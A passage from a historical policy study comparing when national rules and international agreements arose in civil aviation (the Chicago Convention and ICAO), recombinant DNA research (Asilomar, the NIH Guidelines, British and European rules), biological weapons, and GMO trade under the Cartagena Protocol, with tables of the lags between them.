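The conference rejected international ownership early on. The dispute between Britain and the United States lasted longer, and the two governments settled it in secret talks with Canada. The resulting organisation, ICAO, was close to the American plan. On economic matters, it could collect and publish information and do research. A small part of the idea of international ownership remains in Article 77, which allows several countries to run an airline together.

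The Americans had also proposed an agreement to open international routes to competition, but only 16 states signed it. The United States withdrew on 25 July 1946, the day the Senate approved the Chicago Convention. Governments went back to negotiating routes in pairs, often modelling their agreements on the one Britain and the United States made in Bermuda in 1946. The International Air Transport Association, whose members were airlines, set fares and could fine members for undercutting them.

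### How ICAO's standards reach national law

The Chicago Convention, formally the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), needed 26 ratifications and entered into force on 4 April 1947. A provisional organisation had been at work since 6 June 1945. ICAO's Council, which then had 21 elected member states, adopts the technical rules and publishes them as annexes to the treaty.

In 1947 ICAO's assembly defined the two kinds of rule in an annex: a *standard* is a rule whose uniform use is necessary, and a *recommended practice* is one whose uniform use is desirable. States are supposed to follow standards and try to follow recommended practices. National authorities apply the rules to pilots and airlines by writing them into their own regulations, issuing licences and prosecuting offenders.

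Under Article 38, a country that finds a standard impracticable, or wants a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference at once. When the Council amends a standard, a country that does not change its own rules has sixty days to give notice. The Council then tells all the other members. If a country sends no notice, the others may presume that it agrees.

Differing from an ICAO standard can restrict a country's international flights. Members must recognise one another's certificates if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum, but may refuse them otherwise. If an aircraft or pilot falls short of a standard, the certificate must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft or pilot may not fly internationally without permission from each country on the route. Over the high seas, where no country has sovereignty, ICAO's rules of the air bind everyone and states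 cannot file differences.

As a result, most lawyers treated the annexes as recommendations, yet states largely followed them. Around 1960, Sand and colleagues found that no annex had drawn disapproval from many states. The United States could now refuse a particular rule without leaving the treaty, which would have eased the worry that Bouvé discussed.

### The American lags

| International step | Date | Lag from the Air Commerce Act (20 May 1926) |
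|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention signed | 13 October 1919 | −6 years 7 months |
| United States signs the Paris Convention | 31 May 1920 | −6 years |
| Paris Convention in force, ICAN's first meeting | 11 July 1922 | −3 years 10 months |
| Havana Convention signed | 20 February 1928 | +1 year 9 months |
| Chicago Convention signed | 7 December 1944 | +18 years 6½ months |
| Provisional ICAO set up | 6 June 1945 | +19 years |
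| Chicago Convention in force | 4 April 1947 | +20 years 10½ months |

The Paris Convention had been in force for almost four years when the United States passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. The Chicago Convention later replaced both the Paris and Havana conventions. The usual account measures from the first American law to this third international treaty, which makes the delay look far longer than it was.

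The positive lags measure only how long after the Act the United States accepted international rules. It deposited its ratification of the Havana Convention on 17 July 1931, five years after the Act, and joined a worldwide system only in 1947. But when it passed the Act, other governments already had a treaty that it could have joined.

It is also doubtful that the United States was the technology leader in 1926. European airlines had been flying international routes since 1919, while American airlines were only starting to carry mail. By 1944 the United States was clearly ahead, so the usual example pairs its first aviation law, passed when its airlines were behind, with a treaty it negotiated as the leader.

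### What Chicago took from Paris and from the United States

The Chicago Convention took its principles mainly from the Paris Convention. Its Article 1 repeats the Paris article on sovereignty almost word for word. In a June 1946 message to the Senate, President Truman described the treaty as restating and codifying the accepted principles of air law (Truman Library, 1946).

Article 37, which lists the subjects on which ICAO should write standards, also draws on the Paris Convention. It includes all eight subjects of the Paris annexes, from aircraft markings to customs, and adds others such as airports, radio and navigation aids, and accident investigation. The Air Commerce Act had covered airports, navigation aids and accidents, so American practice may have had some influence here. ICAN already dealt with radio, and from 1930 had required airliners carrying ten or more people to have a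 set. Overlapping subjects are not enough to establish whose detailed rules the drafters copied in 1944. That would take a line-by-line comparison of the first ICAO annexes with ICAN's and with the American regulations.

American influence is clearer in the organisation's powers. The United States had argued for a body that was strong on technical matters and weak on economic ones, and largely got one. The right to file differences also suited a government that had defended its simpler regulations against the Paris annexes in the 1920s. ICAO's system combines a common code, as in the Paris Convention, with room for national rules, as in the Havana Convention. Other governments may have wanted that freedom just as much, so the fit with American preferences suggests American influence but doesn't prove it.

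## Recombinant DNA in the laboratory, 1974–1986

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and they put it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it. In the early 1970s, biologists feared that a bacterium carrying new genes might escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued rules for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. The governments of the European Community agreed on a recommendation in 1982, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted one in 1986. These dates fit the claim that national rules come first better than the dates for aviation do. But an international meeting of scientists had agreed on the main safety ideas sixteen months before the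 NIH issued its rules, and a treaty on biological weapons came long before the American law on them.

### The letter and the Asilomar meeting

In June 1973, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy set up a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already given up a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was "really shocked" to learn that other scientists were asking for materials to do the same kind of experiment.

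The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment until the hazards had been better assessed or could be contained. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Such experiments usually used *E. coli* as the host. Strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging potential risks with little data.

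They also asked the director of NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. NIH set up the committee on 7 October 1974.

Histories disagree about how widely scientists observed the pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. The Belgian biosafety service's *Biosafety worldwide* says that only North American researchers followed it at first, and that some Europeans and Japanese joined later. Britain's Medical Research Council instructed its staff to comply, but nobody kept a worldwide register of experiments that could settle the question.

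The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers and journalists. They decided, though not unanimously, that most of the research could resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) explain in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the safeguards for each experiment were to match its estimated risk. Scientists doing minimal-risk work would follow ordinary clinical laboratory practice, such as wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench. Those doing high-risk work would enter through air locks and shower before leaving.

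The participants were encouraged by the idea of breeding weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, which they thought could make the research safer by many orders of magnitude. They also advised against a few experiments for the time being, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

### The NIH Guidelines

The NIH committee turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules. It worked through three versions and settled on one in La Jolla, California, on 5 December 1975. The new director of NIH, Donald Fredrickson, then insisted on a public hearing, to the dismay of the committee's chairman. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson writes that airing the issues openly was the only way to reduce the tension and prepare for criticism. NIH issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976 and described them in its press release (NIH,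 1976) as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains the two kinds of containment on which the rules relied. *Physical containment* keeps organisms inside the laboratory through careful technique, special equipment and special rooms. It had four levels:

- P1 was standard microbiological practice.
- P2 and P3 added increasingly strict measures, such as safety cabinets and rooms at lower air pressure than the rest of the building.
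- P4 was an isolated facility with the strongest protection available.

*Biological containment* relies on organisms that cannot easily survive or pass on their genes outside the laboratory. The first level for *E. coli*, EK1, used K-12, a common laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut. EK2 used a genetically weakened version. In laboratory tests, the inserted DNA could survive outside special conditions at a rate of no more than one in a hundred million. EK3 systems had to pass further tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

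Each permitted experiment needed a level of both physical (P) and biological (EK) containment, so that one barrier could make up for a failure in the other. Putting a mixture of plant DNA fragments into *E. coli* generally required P2 and EK1, while bird DNA required P3 and EK2. DNA from adult primates might contain viruses able to infect people, so it required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. By January 1977, nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so experiments with this DNA could go ahead only in the few P4 laboratories.

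The Guidelines also ruled out some experiments, including any release of modified organisms into the environment. Scientists could not grow more than ten litres of a culture whose recombinant DNA made a harmful product, although the committee could allow exceptions.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, as the NIH committee became known, kept working after it drafted the rules. It evaluated the weakened bacteria and recommended which ones the director should certify as EK2 or EK3. If a scientist disagreed with the NIH reviewers about how dangerous a project was, the dispute could go to the committee. The committee also discussed changes to the rules, but the director made the final decision.

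In 1976, thirteen of the fourteen members of NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee were scientists, and the other was a professor of public affairs. Critics objected to the way NIH changed and administered the rules. In December 1978 the government added fourteen members, six of whom were not biologists. From then on, NIH had to publish each proposed change to the rules at least 30 days before the committee debated it in public.

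### Why the rules did not bind companies

NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories, but it could set conditions on its funding. The Guidelines therefore governed its own laboratories and those of its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies that paid for research, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, adopted the same rules for their grantees. A university scientist who broke the rules could lose federal money, but this penalty did not reach companies that paid for their own research.

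An enforceable funding condition is a binding national rule by the definition used for the other cases, but this one covered only part of the country's research. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reports that most companies complied voluntarily. They had some reason to hesitate, since NIH could give only limited protection to trade secrets they sent to the committee. Several states and towns also passed their own rules, and Fredrickson worried that American researchers would face different rules in each place.

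Congress could have closed these gaps. In 1977 and 1978 it considered twelve bills on recombinant DNA research. Some would have stopped the research until its risks were assessed, and others would have required licences for scientists and laboratories. One Senate bill and one House bill got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

Fredrickson thinks Congress passed no law mainly because scientists opposed it. In February 1977, NIH invited leading researchers to hear passages from the proposed laws, including those setting heavy penalties. The researchers and their organisations soon appealed strongly to Congress. Supporters of a law also disagreed about whether it should override stricter local rules.

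Meanwhile the research had begun to look safer. Fredrickson concedes that the molecular biologists who wrote the Guidelines had consulted too few infectious disease experts. These experts thought it unlikely that anyone could turn *E. coli* K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Johnson reports that, by 1982, many people believed the early estimates of risk had been too high.

Fredrickson was an interested party, and he compared parts of the bills to something medieval. His account is good evidence that scientists lobbied hard, but it cannot show that their lobbying mattered more than the falling estimates of risk. The two influences are hard to separate because the evidence behind those lower estimates also gave the scientists a better argument.

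The same evidence led NIH to relax its own rules. In July 1981 it exempted most research with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and another scientist proposed making the Guidelines voluntary. The committee rejected the idea in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. If the proposal had succeeded, the United States would have had no binding national rule on the research less than six years after adopting one.

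### Britain's advisory group

British officials had begun to study the problem before Asilomar. A working party under Lord Ashby published a report on the benefits and hazards in January 1975, and a second, under Sir Robert Williams, began to draft a code of practice that August. The government accepted the Williams group's main recommendations a year later (Hansard, 1976).

The Williams report led to the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. Laboratories would tell the group about each planned experiment, and it would assess the hazards and advise on precautions. Hansard lists its first thirteen members, who included the head of the government's microbiological research centre at Porton Down and people from the companies Beechams and ICI. The government planned to add representatives of employees.

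The scheme was voluntary at first, and 27 centres reported about 100 experiments in 1977, according to a newspaper report, *New rules for genetic biologists* (The Press, 1978). Some companies were reluctant to take part because they feared for their commercial secrets. The education secretary, Shirley Williams, told Parliament that the group had talked with six of them, including Glaxo and ICI (Hansard, *Genetic engineering and manipulation*). The group set up a special procedure for confidential proposals. Ten of the 13 ordinary members of the subcommittee that considered this procedure worked for drug or chemical companies.

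From 1 August 1978, new regulations required anyone planning such experiments to notify both the advisory group and the Health and Safety Executive, the agency that inspects workplaces. Companies now had the same duty as universities. The government needed no new statute because the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 already let it make rules for employers. In the United States, a committee of federal agencies had concluded that only a new law could extend the NIH rules to all research. The British regulations did much of what the failed American bills had been meant to do.

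The British regulations demanded much less, however. They covered notification, and Williams said it would be premature to consider licensing laboratories. The safety code remained voluntary, although inspectors could enforce the precautions that the group recommended. The United States had an extensive written code, while Britain began with minimum rules and let them develop case by case, an approach Fredrickson compared to common law. Singer found the British definitions somewhat stricter for the lower levels of physical containment and the American ones stricter for the highest. The British code prohibited no experiment outright.

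Britain also relaxed its controls as the risks came to look smaller. By 1982 laboratories had to give advance notice only of higher-risk experiments and could report the others up to a year afterwards.

### How the rules spread

NIH set out to spread its rules abroad. On the day it released them, the head of its recombinant DNA office left for Geneva to brief the World Health Organization's research advisers. He was also due to brief the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientific body, and officials in Britain. NIH sent copies to the science attachés of embassies in Washington.

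Other countries soon had guidelines that drew on the American rules, the British ones or both, according to the Directorate General for Research and Documentation's *Note on Community action and national legislation concerning recombinant DNA work* (1982), written for the European Parliament. The European Molecular Biology Organization and the European Science Foundation, an association of research funders, made this easier by reviewing the rules and recommending how to apply them. Few of these countries had binding rules, though. Within the European Community, only West Germany and the Netherlands had clearly said they would follow Britain in regulating the research.

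The Belgian history says that a request from the World Health Organization helped to prompt the NIH Guidelines, but the letter it cites is dated 27 December 1976, six months after NIH issued them. The letter is therefore not evidence that an international institution started the process, though the organisation may have encouraged other countries to adopt similar rules.

The European Community came close to adopting a binding law. In December 1978, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have required member states to register and authorise potentially hazardous work, with each country setting its own safety levels. The British government agreed with a House of Lords committee that the draft was too restrictive (Hansard, 1980).

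In July 1980 the Commission of the European Communities replaced the directive with a non-binding recommendation. In its *Draft Council Recommendation concerning the registration of recombinant DNA (desoxyribonucleic acid) work* (1980), it now judged that the risks were probably non-existent or small. A committee of the European Parliament rejected a return to the directive by nine votes to eight.

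The Council of the European Communities' *Council Recommendation of 30 June 1982 concerning the registration of work* (1982) asked each country to keep an inventory of recombinant DNA work, so that it could trace the source if a hazard turned out to be real. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (84) 16* (1984) offered a similar system to a larger group of countries and noted that not all of them had rules on the subject. For countries without rules, which were typical in this case, the international recommendation came first.

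After three years of work, an OECD group of experts produced a report, later known as the Blue Book, on the safety of using the technology outside the laboratory, in industry, agriculture and the environment. In its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Safety Considerations* (1986), the OECD asked members to apply the report's principles. Under these principles, factories could use low-risk organisms with ordinary good industrial practice. Organisms meant for the environment needed independent review, case by case, and developers were to move in steps from the laboratory to the greenhouse and then to small and large field trials.

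The OECD's members also agreed that there was no scientific basis for laws aimed specifically at recombinant organisms, and that it was too early for general international guidelines on using them in agriculture and the environment. Governments later disagreed sharply about these uses, and many negotiated the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in modified organisms.

| International step | Date | Lag from the NIH Guidelines (23 June 1976) | Lag from the British regulations (1 August 1978) |
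|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' letter | 26 July 1974 | −1 year 11 months | −4 years |
| Asilomar meeting | February 1975 | −1 year 4 months | −3 years 5 months |
| European Community recommendation | 30 June 1982 | +6 years | +3 years 11 months |
| Council of Europe recommendation | 25 September 1984 | +8 years 3 months | +6 years 2 months |
| OECD recommendation | 16 July 1986 | +10 years | +7 years 11 months |

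The European recommendations of 1982 and 1984 covered laboratory research, as the NIH Guidelines did, and followed them by six to eight years. This is a fairer measure of the delay than the ten years to the OECD recommendation, which dealt mainly with factories and fields. The British regulations, which also applied to companies, came only four years before the first European recommendation.

None of these steps was a binding international agreement on laboratory work. Nye's idea that states learn slowly fits this case badly, since governments and scientists learned a good deal about the risks within four or five years and concluded that they needed fewer rules. During this period, the American bills failed and the European directive was abandoned. An observer in 1982 could reasonably have found the lack of a treaty reassuring, but only because of the evidence about *E. coli*, since the delay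 itself was not evidence about the safety of the research.

### Whether Asilomar was an international first step

Asilomar was arguably the first international step. One of its five organisers, Sydney Brenner, worked for Britain's Medical Research Council, and the participants hoped that all nations would match safeguards to risks in a consistent way. According to Johnson, the NIH committee formalised the Asilomar report into the national Guidelines, and both documents matched containment to risk and listed experiments to defer. If Asilomar counts, the American lag is minus sixteen months, meaning that the international step came before the national rule.

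But the scientists at Asilomar did not represent governments and could make promises only about their own conduct, so the meeting did not produce a declaration in the sense used for the atomic energy statement of 1945, which came from governments. The meeting was also largely an American project. The US National Academy of Sciences organised it, and NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for it.

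National work on the rules had also started before the international meeting. The NIH committee had existed for four months, and the Ashby report had just appeared. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that national bodies in many countries were already drafting codes. A committee of American scientists had asked NIH for guidelines in its 1974 letter, so the United States would probably have written some without an international meeting, though they might have looked quite different.

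On balance, Asilomar should not count as an international step when measuring the lags, which makes the European recommendation of 1982 the first. Excluding it has a drawback, because the meeting partly served as an international standard by giving scientists in several countries a common starting point. This may also help to explain why governments were slow to negotiate a standard. Their advisers already agreed on the main principles, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Recommendation 934 (1982)* (1982) described national rules as converging "by different routes".

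### Biological weapons

For biological weapons, the treaty came before the American statute. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The United States joined that day. Congress did not make it a specific federal crime for individuals to develop or possess biological weapons until the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act became law on 22 May 1990. The American lag is minus 15 years and two months from the treaty's entry into force, and minus 18 years from its signing.

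President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before the treaty, and this probably made the negotiations easier. But his decision was a policy for the government's own programme, which a later president could have reversed, and it put no legal duty on private citizens. Britain followed much the same order as it had with the Paris Convention on aviation, passing its Biological Weapons Act in February 1974, after the treaty was signed but before it entered into force.

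The order probably differed because the two sets of rules served different purposes. A government that makes its laboratories safer protects its own people even if no other country does the same, but one that gives up a weapon has a strong reason to want its rivals to give it up at the same time. The treaty was therefore mainly a bargain between states about their own programmes. Article IV required each member to ban the same activities within its territory but set no deadline.

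The delay left a gap in the American rules on recombinant DNA. In June 1982, the NIH committee considered banning the use of the technique to develop biological weapons. Johnson reports that it decided against the ban because it judged the Convention broad enough to cover the technique. But the Convention placed its duties on governments, and Congress did not pass the criminal law that applied them to individuals until eight years later.

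## Genetically modified organisms in fields and trade, 1986–2003

In the mid-1980s, companies wanted to plant genetically modified crops in fields and spray modified bacteria on plants, which the first American rules on recombinant DNA had forbidden. Denmark and the United States both adopted policies on such releases in June 1986, and the European Community passed two laws in 1990. The first treaty on the subject, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, took effect in September 2003, more than a decade after these rules. But many developing countries joined the Protocol before they had any national law on modified organisms.

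### Why release and export were different

The main safeguards in the laboratory rules, sealed rooms and weakened bacteria, do not suit an organism that has to work outdoors. In the 1980s a Californian company wanted to spray strawberry plants with bacteria modified to reduce frost damage. The bacteria had to live on the leaves to work.

A mistake outdoors could also be hard to undo. The Council of the European Communities gave this as a reason for legislating in *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), which notes that released organisms may reproduce and cross frontiers, perhaps with irreversible effects. *An International Approach to Biotechnology Safety*, a paper for UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, considers whether modified organisms could establish themselves in the environment and become pests.

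Whether a genetically modified organism is safe depends on where it goes. Maize has wild relatives nearby to cross with in Mexico but not in Iowa. A government's approval of a seed for its own farmers therefore does not settle whether the seed is safe elsewhere, and the importing country may have had no say in that approval. Laboratory work had raised this problem only if an organism escaped, but trade would deliberately move living organisms between countries.

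The evidence that had reassured governments about laboratories was of little help in judging the use of modified organisms in fields, because most of it concerned one laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12. The OECD's experts conceded in 1986 that methods for judging environmental risks were less developed than those for judging risks in factories.

American officials still thought the difference was easy to exaggerate. Farmers had introduced new plants and microbes for decades, generally without harm, and had simple ways to limit their spread, such as covering a plant's reproductive parts.

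### Existing laws in the United States

In the spring of 1984, the Reagan administration formed a working group to decide whether the laws on ordinary products were adequate for the products of biotechnology. The group concluded that they mostly were, arguing that they could protect the public sooner than new legislation and that no single statute could easily cover everything from vaccines to pesticides. The Office of Science and Technology Policy published the resulting *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* on 26 June 1986.

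Under the Framework, a product's use determined which agency reviewed it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled drugs and most foods, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled microbes used as pesticides. Modified crops went to the Department of Agriculture, and also to the FDA if people would eat them. Anyone wanting to release a crop containing genes from a plant pest needed a permit from the Department of Agriculture.

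The agencies also agreed to review more closely any microbe that combined genes from different genera, could cause disease, or had genes from an organism that could. A microbe modified only with genes from its own genus, none of them from a disease-causing organism, just had to be reported to the EPA.

Unlike the NIH Guidelines, the product laws also bound companies that took no federal money. The EPA, for example, had authority over all field research on microbial pesticides, whoever paid for it.

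The Framework was a statement of policy, and the binding rules were in existing statutes whose drafters had not been thinking of biotechnology. The agencies' powers overlapped in some places and left gaps in others. The EPA's requirements would apply to outdoor use of some engineered microbes only under a rule that the agency had not yet proposed.

A White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1986) calls the United States the world leader in biotechnology. This was self-praise, but the description is fair, so the United States is the technology leader in this case. The administration also wanted countries to align their national rules and avoid trade barriers to biotechnology products.

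To support American policy, the Office of Science and Technology Policy cited an OECD report in which experts rejected special laws on recombinant DNA. American experts had helped to write the report, so it was not independent support.

### Denmark's act and the European directives

Denmark, an OECD member, had passed such a law, the Environment and Gene Technology Act, on 4 June 1986, three weeks before the American announcement and six weeks before the OECD adopted its recommendation. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* reported that no other country had dealt with the subject by act of parliament.

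The Act banned the release of modified organisms unless the environment minister approved it "in special cases". Factories also needed the minister's approval to discharge waste water containing modified organisms, much as heavily polluting industries did. The law followed several years of heated public debate. Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, calls the law a virtual ban and adds that parliament paid for a public information campaign from 1987 to 1990 because legislation alone could not win public trust.

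Under the American Framework, officials considered what a product was for and whether it had risky traits. Danish law required permission before any product made with gene technology could go outdoors. A conventionally bred crop and a modified one with the same trait could therefore face very different rules in Denmark.

The European Community chose an approach closer to Denmark's. On 23 April 1990 its member governments adopted two directives, which are laws that each member must write into its own legislation. One covered work in laboratories and factories, and the other covered releases into the environment.

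The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/219/EEC* (1990) regulated the contained use of genetically modified microbes. It sorted them into two risk groups and separated small-scale research, of about ten litres or less, from larger or commercial work. A laboratory had to notify the authorities before first using its premises. For lower-risk microbes, work could start if the authorities had not objected within 90 days. Higher-risk work needed their consent, and they had to ensure an emergency plan was in place where necessary. Member states had until 23 October 1991 to comply.

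The directive on releases was stricter, because a field trial could not begin without the national authority's written consent, and silence never counted as permission. Anyone planning a trial had to send the authority a technical dossier and a risk assessment. The authority then had 90 days to reply, not counting time spent waiting for more information or consulting the public. Trials were to move outdoors step by step, with each stage depending on the results of the last.

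To sell a modified seed, a company applied in the country where the seed would first go on the market. If that country's authority was satisfied, it sent the dossier to the European Commission, which passed it to the other member states. They had 60 days to object, and any objection they could not settle went through a Community procedure. Once approved, the seed could be used across the Community under the conditions of the consent.

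Denmark, which had a stricter law than its neighbours, now had to accept products that the Community had approved unless it invoked a safeguard procedure for cases of risk. According to Toft, it relaxed its ban in a revised law of 1991 in response to the Community's directive on releases.

The change did not lead to commercial planting. Pagh (2006), in *GMO regulation in Denmark*, counts 40 Danish decisions on experimental releases up to 2003, with permits for potatoes, maize, rape, sugar beet and fodder turnips. Companies had made only one application to market a crop, a fodder beet, and it was stuck because the Community had stopped taking final decisions on such approvals in the late 1990s.

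The directives count as national rules here, but for Denmark they were also an international step, taken three years and ten months after its own act. Member countries without a law of their own passed one because of the directives.

### From Rio to Montreal

International bodies took an early interest in biotechnology safety. UNIDO, the World Health Organization and the UN Environment Programme formed an informal working group on it, which met in Vienna in January 1986. Two years later, scientists at a conference in Cardiff called for international guidelines on releasing genetically modified organisms. According to Dixon's *Genetic Engineers Call for Regulation*, they made no formal recommendation but asked a British colleague, John Beringer, to take their concerns to the OECD.

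The first treaty to deal with genetically modified organisms was the Convention on Biological Diversity, which opened for signature at the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992 and entered into force on 29 December 1993. Article 8(g) required members, as far as possible, to control the risks of modified organisms likely to harm the environment. Article 19(3) asked them to consider whether they needed a protocol (an additional treaty) on the safe transfer, handling and use of such organisms.

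On 17 November 1995, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity decided to develop a biosafety protocol. Their mandate, repeated in the Protocol's opening recitals, focused on genetically modified organisms crossing borders and on procedures for *advance informed agreement*. Under these procedures, an importing country learns about an organism and decides whether to accept it before it arrives.

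A working group negotiated the treaty from 1996 and was due to finish at Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Most developing countries wanted a broad treaty that also covered grain for food, animal feed and processing. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay, known as the Miami Group, wanted to keep bulk grain out of the consent procedure. Grain from many farms is mixed in silos and ships, so applying the rules for seed to it would have been costly. The Miami Group also wanted the treaty to leave trade rules intact, while the European Community wanted room to refuse imports when the science was uncertain. The meeting ended without an agreement.

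After informal talks, the delegates met again in Montreal and adopted the Protocol on 29 January 2000. They left bulk grain out of the consent procedure but required its documents to state that it "may contain" modified organisms. They allowed an importer to act even when the science was uncertain. On trade, they declared that the Protocol did not change members' rights under existing agreements but was not subordinate to those agreements, so both sides could claim that the text supported their position.

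### How one shipment of seed gets permission

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to sell insect-resistant maize seed to farmers in Kenya, where nobody has imported it before. Both countries are members of the Protocol, and the seed is meant for planting, so the full procedure applies.

1. Brazil notifies the Kenyan authority in writing or makes the company do so. The notice identifies the maize and its new trait, gives the quantity and intended use, reports whether Brazil has approved the seed, and includes a risk assessment.
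2. Kenya acknowledges the notice within 90 days. It confirms whether the information is complete and whether it will decide under its own law or the Protocol's procedure.
3. Kenya assesses the risks, or requires the company to do so and to pay for it. The assessors might ask whether pollen could carry the new gene into local maize and whether the plant would harm insects other than the pest.
4. Within 270 days of receiving the notice, Kenya approves the seed (with or without conditions), refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. Days spent waiting for information do not count.
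5. If Kenya approves, the seed travels with documents that identify it as modified and give a contact for further information.

If Kenya misses a deadline, the company cannot treat its silence as consent. Kenya must give reasons for its decision unless it approves the seed without conditions. It also reports the decision to the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online information exchange that the Protocol created. Later shipments of the same seed for the same use need no new procedure, but Kenya can change its decision if new scientific information appears.

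If the company sent the same maize as animal feed, Kenya would receive no individual notice. Instead, a member that approves a crop that may be exported for food, feed or processing must inform the others through the Clearing-House within 15 days. Kenya could then restrict the grain under its own law. The consent procedure also excludes seed in transit and organisms for contained use, and the Protocol does not apply to human medicines that other international agreements cover.

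### Two national models, and who stayed out

The procedure for seed closely resembles the one in the European directive on releases. In both, the applicant sends a dossier to a national authority, which assesses the risks case by case and must consent in writing before planting. Both depend on how an organism was made, so a conventionally bred seed with the same trait needs no such consent.

Applying the same approach to grain would have let other countries require a type of approval that the United States had decided in 1986 not to create. The American government had already asked for harmonised rules without trade barriers, and grain exporters pressed for much the same at Cartagena. The dispute was therefore partly between two existing sets of national rules.

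Commercial interest also explains much of the dispute. In 2000 the United States, Argentina and Canada grew nearly all the world's modified crops, and their governments might have opposed controls on grain whatever their domestic laws. Developing countries had no domestic regulatory model to defend, and they pressed for the widest coverage. Many wanted the treaty because they lacked the laws and experts to check imports on their own.

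The membership list fits both explanations. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*, Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but never ratified, while the United States and Australia never signed. The United States could not have ratified anyway, because it is not a member of the Convention on Biological Diversity and only members can join the Protocol.

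Brazil, a large soya exporter, did join the Protocol, in November 2003. Paraguay followed in 2004 and Uruguay, once in the Miami Group, in 2011. Brazil had passed a special biosafety law in 1995, so its domestic rules were already closer to the European model. It also had less trade to protect than Argentina, because it had barely begun to grow modified crops legally when the Protocol took effect. Its decision to join could therefore reflect its national regulatory model, its commercial interest, or both.

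Members of the Protocol can still trade with non-members. An American seed company that exports to Kenya has to follow Kenyan law, so the United States cannot exempt its exporters from other countries' consent rules by staying out of the Protocol. It can avoid only the duties that the Protocol places on exporting governments.

### Countries that joined before they had a law

The Protocol needed 50 ratifications and entered into force on 11 September 2003. On that day it bound 50 countries and the European Union, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House. They included France, India and Mexico, but also Bhutan, Djibouti, Lesotho, Nauru and Niue. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026) shows 173 members on 6 July 2026, including the EU, so most joined after the treaty took effect.

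Many of these members had no biosafety law when they joined. In 2001 the UN Environment Programme began a project to help them prepare, with money from the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries. The project was meant to help about 100 governments draft national biosafety frameworks, and more than 120 eventually took part. A framework typically set out a policy, a system for handling applications and a way to consult the public, often with a draft law.

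The project's size suggests that the treaty came before a national law in dozens of countries, but an exact count would require the date of each country's first binding rule. Some participants already had rules, and others drafted a framework without passing it. Uganda ratified the Protocol in 2001, but its president sent back the biosafety bills that parliament passed in 2017 and 2018.

Kenya shows the usual order more clearly. It was the first country to sign the Protocol, on 15 May 2000, and ratified it in January 2002. Its research council had issued biosafety guidelines in the 1990s, but the country had no biosafety statute until the Biosafety Act of 2009. Nigeria ratified the Protocol in 2003 and passed its biosafety law in 2015.

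Several larger developing countries legislated before the Protocol. India issued rules in 1989, and South Africa passed its Genetically Modified Organisms Act in 1997. South Africa later attached the Protocol, in the text of the Convention on Biological Diversity, to that Act, so the treaty also changed the law of a country that had legislated early.

| National rule | Date | Lag to adoption (29 January 2000) | Lag to entry into force (11 September 2003) |
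|---|---|---|---|
| United States, NIH Guidelines | 23 June 1976 | +23 years 7 months | +27 years 2½ months |
| Denmark, Environment and Gene Technology Act | 4 June 1986 | +13 years 8 months | +17 years 3 months |
| United States, Coordinated Framework | 26 June 1986 | +13 years 7 months | +17 years 2½ months |
| European Community, two directives | 23 April 1990 | +9 years 9 months | +13 years 4½ months |
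| South Africa, Genetically Modified Organisms Act | 1997 | about +3 years | about +6 years |
| Kenya, Biosafety Act | 2009 | about −9 years | about −5½ years |
| Nigeria, biosafety law | 2015 | about −15 years | about −11½ years |

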